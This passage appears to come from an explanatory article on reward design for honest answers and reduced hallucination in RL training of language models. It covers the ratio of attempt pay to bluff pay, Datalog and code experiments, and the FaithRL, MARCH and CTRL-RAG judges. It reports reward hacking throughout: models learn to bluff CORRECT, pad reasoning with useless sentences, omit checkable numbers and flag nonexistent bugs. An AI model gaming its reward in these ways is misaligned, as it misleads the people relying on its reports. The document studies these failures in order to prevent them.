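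Whether training encourages bluffing depends on what each answer earns. Let b be the pay for CORRECT, r the pay for a valid counterexample, and p the share of attempted counterexamples that are valid. On a buggy program, a bluff always earns b and an attempt earns pr on average. If k of the n answers in a group are bluffs and the rest are attempts, the expected average reward is:

average = (k × b + (n − k) × pr) / n

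Subtracting this average from what each kind of answer earns gives the expected advantages:

advantage of a bluff = (n − k)/n × (b − pr)

advantage of an attempt = k/n × (pr − b)

In a group with both kinds of answer, the two fractions are positive, so the direction depends only on whether pr is larger than b. Training favors attempts when:

pr / b > 1

If 70 percent of attempts succeed, and the reward is 0.3 for answering CORRECT and r = 0.4 for a valid counterexample, then an attempt's average reward is 0.28, and its ratio to the reward for CORRECT is 0.93. In a group of four bluffs and four attempts, each bluff then has an expected advantage of +0.01 and each attempt −0.01. These advantages are tiny, but in expectation they favor bluffing in every mixed group. Raising r to 0.5 increases the ratio to 1.17, so training favors attempts.

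The same comparison gives the abstention threshold L / (1 + L) when "I don't know" is the answer with a guaranteed reward. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this threshold on grade-school math with a small model that was right 70 percent of the time when it answered, so abstaining became the better choice at a penalty of 2.34. When trained with a quarter of that penalty, the model abstained on 1 to 3 percent of problems. With four times the 2.34 penalty, it abstained on at least 99 percent, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

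The derivation and the training runs both leave out GRPO's usual division by the group's standard deviation, which would move the threshold. For one of their models, Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that the threshold would drop to r = b, so the reward for a valid attempt would only have to be slightly higher than the reward for a bluff.

### Real checks and random pay

Most of their experiments used Datalog, a simple logic language. Each problem lists some facts and rules, such as "p3 follows from p1 and p2", and asks whether a goal follows from them. A program can check both answers, using a proof for DERIVABLE and a complete list of everything that follows from the facts for UNDERIVABLE. Bottman and Oblomkov nevertheless gave a reward of 0.6 for answering DERIVABLE without a valid proof, to imitate the answer CORRECT, which can't be checked. They measured honesty as the share of underivable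 problems on which the model answered UNDERIVABLE.

As a control, they replaced the check with a random reward. An answer of UNDERIVABLE received r with a probability equal to the model's success rate before training, whether or not the list was right. Both rewards therefore had the same average at the start. The table shows final honesty, in percent, for a model with 3 billion parameters and a starting success rate of 0.77. The runs at 0.95 lasted 160 steps and the others 100.

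| pr/b at the start | Pay after a real check | Random pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.93 | 35 and 76 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 68 to 85 | 0 to 1 |
| 1.07 | 94 and 96 | 87 |
| 3.00 | 100 | 100 |

Checked and random rewards gave similar results when the starting ratio was well above or well below 1, but very different results when it was just below 1. A real check rewards only valid lists, so the model gets better at writing them. At a starting ratio of 0.95, the success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which lifted the ratio above 1 before bluffs had replaced the attempts. With random rewards, a better list did not receive a higher reward, and every run that started below 1 collapsed. Luck also matters in this narrow range, as the two checked runs at 0.93 differed only in the order of their training data, yet one ended at 76 percent and the other at 35 percent.

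Bottman and Oblomkov tried seven combinations of model and task, and no run with a ratio above 1 collapsed, which they defined as ending with honesty at or below 20 percent. They also made a low reward for attempts less risky by preparing the model first. On problems with longer proofs, they began by rewarding only valid certificates, which raised the model's success rate from 0.66 to 0.77. They then trained it under a reward that had left the unprepared model at 20 to 47 percent honesty, and it ended at 78 to 82 percent.

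The reward changed the collapsed models' output, but apparently not their ability to distinguish derivable problems from underivable ones. Before training, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal state. After the collapse, the same classifier still ranked a random derivable problem above a random underivable one 92 to 99 percent of the time.

### The early dip and the cost of paying too much

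On code, a ratio just above 1 wasn't enough for a quick recovery. This table shows results for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, in percent. Before this training, the model correctly classified 66 percent of buggy programs and 80 percent of correct ones.

| pr/b | Buggy called buggy, lowest point | Buggy called buggy, step 100 | Correct called correct, step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 1.25 | 0 | 39 | 97 |
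| 2.00 | 50 | 74 | 79 |
| 3.00 | 87 | 93 | 45 |

The dip at 1.25 comes from the correct programs, which made up half of the training data. CORRECT is the right answer to them, and early in training every update that teaches the model to say so also makes it likelier to say so about buggy programs. Once the model reliably calls the correct programs correct, all the answers in their groups agree and the pull fades. Bottman and Oblomkov add a term for it, κ, so that honesty rises at a given step only if:

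pr / b > 1 + κ

On code, they estimate the right-hand side at about 2.1 before training. Strictly, p here gives more weight to programs on which the model is still inconsistent. Between 1 and 2.1, honesty should first fall and then recover, if some attempts remain after the fall.

They tested this explanation by leaving the correct programs out of training. At a ratio of 1.25, the model called 92 percent of buggy programs buggy after ten steps, compared with 26 percent in the ordinary run. But by step 30 it called every correct program buggy too. The correct programs slow training, but only they keep the model from calling every program buggy, much as answerable questions keep a model from always saying "I don't know".

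Rewarding bug reports too heavily has a similar effect. At a ratio of 3, the model found 93 percent of the bugs but accepted only 45 percent of correct programs. For Phi-3.5-mini, the other code model, the share of correct programs accepted fell from 74 to 52 percent. A designer who counted only the bugs found would have judged this reward the best of the four, although it taught the models to report defects that don't exist. Bottman and Oblomkov predict that the damage begins at a ratio of about 2.2, which leaves hardly any room between the ratios that cause a dip and those that cause false alarms.

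These code results come from one run per setting, and no model in the study had more than 3.8 billion parameters. The study also did not test whether honesty about programs or logic carries over to summaries. It is still sound practice to measure p on the model that will be used in training, keep the ratio above 1 with some margin, and track both kinds of error. Where both answers have certificates, rewarding only certificates is simpler. In Datalog runs with that reward, the honesty rate stayed between 90 and 99.5 percent throughout.

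Like CORRECT, the answer "The document doesn't mention this" can't be established by a short piece of evidence. Generated contexts make it easier to check, because the designer knows what went into the document and can reward the answer only when it is true. With a real transcript, someone would first have to find out whether the transcript mentions it.

### Judge models on realistic text

The rival approach keeps realistic text and accepts an imperfect check. Three methods from 2026 apply it to questions about supplied documents.

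Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, trained small reasoning models with a method called FaithRL. A small detector, HHEM-2.1, classifies each sentence of a model's reasoning as supported or unsupported. If the final answer matches the known one, each supported sentence gets a reward of 1 and each unsupported sentence gets −1. If the final answer is wrong, all of the reasoning gets −1. When the detector flags a sentence as unsupported, the model also writes a new continuation from the point just before it, so that training can compare the two versions.

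*MARCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the model check itself. After answering, the model turns the important numbers in its answer into questions. It then answers those questions from the documents, without seeing its original answer. The original answer earns 0 if all the numbers match and −1 if any differ.

Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CTRL-RAG*, use no verdict at all. They measure how much less probable the model's answer becomes when one of the documents that support it is missing:

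reward = [log P(answer, all documents) − log P(answer, one supporting document removed)] / √(number of tokens)

They use the supporting document whose removal lowers the answer's probability most and ignore differences below a threshold. If removing it lowers the log-probability of a 36-token answer by 12, the reward is 12 / 6 = 2. An answer the model would have given from memory loses little probability, so its reward is small.

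### What the judges cost

In FaithRL, the detector took 13 to 16 percent of the training time, but two of the three models still trained faster than with ordinary GRPO. Qwen3-1.7B needed 29.3 GPU hours instead of 35.6 because it generated about 231 tokens per answer instead of 1,805, which saved more time than the detector used. The third model also generated shorter answers, but its training took longer, 32.9 GPU hours instead of 23.5.

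MARCH needs neither human labels nor a separate judge, but the model has to write the questions and answer them several times so that a majority vote can settle each number. CTRL-RAG has to recompute the probability of every answer with documents removed. It also needs someone to have marked which documents support the correct answer, as the creators of its training questions had done.

### What the judges miss

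Nie and colleagues compared the detector with human annotators on 200 answers and reported a recall of 83 percent and a precision of 86 percent. If these figures refer to unsupported sentences, the detector misses about one in six of them, and about one in seven of the sentences it flags is actually supported.

The choice of judge can decide whether training helps at all. Nie and colleagues repeated their training with Qwen3-8B, a general language model, in place of the detector. This table gives the average percentage of final answers that a larger model, Qwen3-32B, judged faithful to the documents:

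| Model in training | Before | HHEM-2.1 as judge | Qwen3-8B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.2 | 79.8 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 81.3 | 83.5 | 76.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.1 | 91.5 | 83.4 |

With Qwen3-8B as the judge, two of the three models became less faithful than before training. Rewarding only correct final answers had a similar effect on Qwen3-1.7B, lowering its score to 81.8 percent, so for this model the weaker judge was hardly better than no judge.

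All three rewards also had loopholes. In FaithRL, models padded their reasoning with true but useless sentences, since each one earned a point. One model, asked which of two films had the older director, kept restating who had directed which film. Nie and colleagues added a penalty for sentences that repeat earlier ones. Models trained with CTRL-RAG's reward wrote long, repetitive answers that hit the length limit when the reward wasn't divided by length. The reward can also favor an answer taken accurately from the wrong document, so Tan and colleagues multiply it by a score for whether the answer contains the known correct one.

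Comparing pr with b predicts MARCH's loophole. Under the published rule, an answer with numbers earns 0 if they all match and −1 otherwise. An answer without numbers always earns 0 because it contains nothing to check. Adding 1 to every payoff gives b = 1 and r = 1, so pr/b equals p, which is below 1 for any model that makes mistakes. The reward therefore favors leaving numbers out. Li and colleagues found that the model submitted fewer numbers for checking as training went on, and that telling it to write at least three questions per answer slowed the decline considerably.

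Checking only numbers also misses most kinds of invention. In an example from Li and colleagues, a model uses seven headings to describe a form of parkinsonism found in Guadeloupe, but the questions cover only percentages from three of them. They don't check what the model says about whether patients respond to the drug levodopa, what brain scans show or which fruit may cause the disease. MARCH works on realistic text, but it makes checking easy by narrowing what it compares, the same compromise synthetic tasks make.

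The reported gains are nevertheless large. MARCH raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on FACTS Grounding, which tests whether a document supports an answer, from 57.1 to 85.2 percent. Some caution is necessary because Li and colleagues chose the version of the model with the best average on the same tests that they report, and because a language model did the scoring.

CTRL-RAG's gains are smaller. On PRGB, a test designed to separate reading from memory, Qwen3-8B scored 86.7 percent when trained with a correctness reward, 88.1 with the new reward and 89.4 with both. Tan and colleagues describe a margin of over 3 points in every comparison, but the new reward and the correctness reward tied at 76.6 when the model answered without reasoning first.

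### How much of the 2023 argument is left

Jones and colleagues argued in 2023 that language models were too slow, expensive and unreliable to judge hallucination during training. Expense is now much less of a problem, at least for short documents, because a detector can take a sixth of the training time or less. A detector can also check the kind of text that people care about, so the developer doesn't have to hope that what the model learns from name lists will carry over to that text.

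Occasional errors by the checker needn't ruin the training either. Bottman and Oblomkov cite an analysis by Rad and colleagues in which a noisy checker reverses learning only if it accepts wrong answers more often than right ones. By that standard, a detector as accurate as HHEM-2.1 is well above the minimum.

That margin is an average, though. If a judge always misses one kind of fabrication, that kind is rewarded without verification, as CORRECT is. A program that looks up names also has blind spots, such as the empty answer, but its designer can list them in advance, which nobody can do for a neural detector.

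Document length is another reason for doubt, because FaithRL limited prompts to 2,048 tokens, far less than a transcript of an hour-long meeting, and Reflection AI found that judges become less reliable as the context grows. Planted and computed answers avoid this problem, so the advantage of synthetic tasks is clearest for long documents.

The two approaches overlap in practice, as they did in Beam's training. FaithRL and the best version of CTRL-RAG both rely on questions with known answers, and use a model's output only to grade what can't be checked against those answers. None of the papers on FaithRL, MARCH and CTRL-RAG compares its reward with training on a synthetic task, so it is unclear which approach reduces hallucination more for the same amount of computation.
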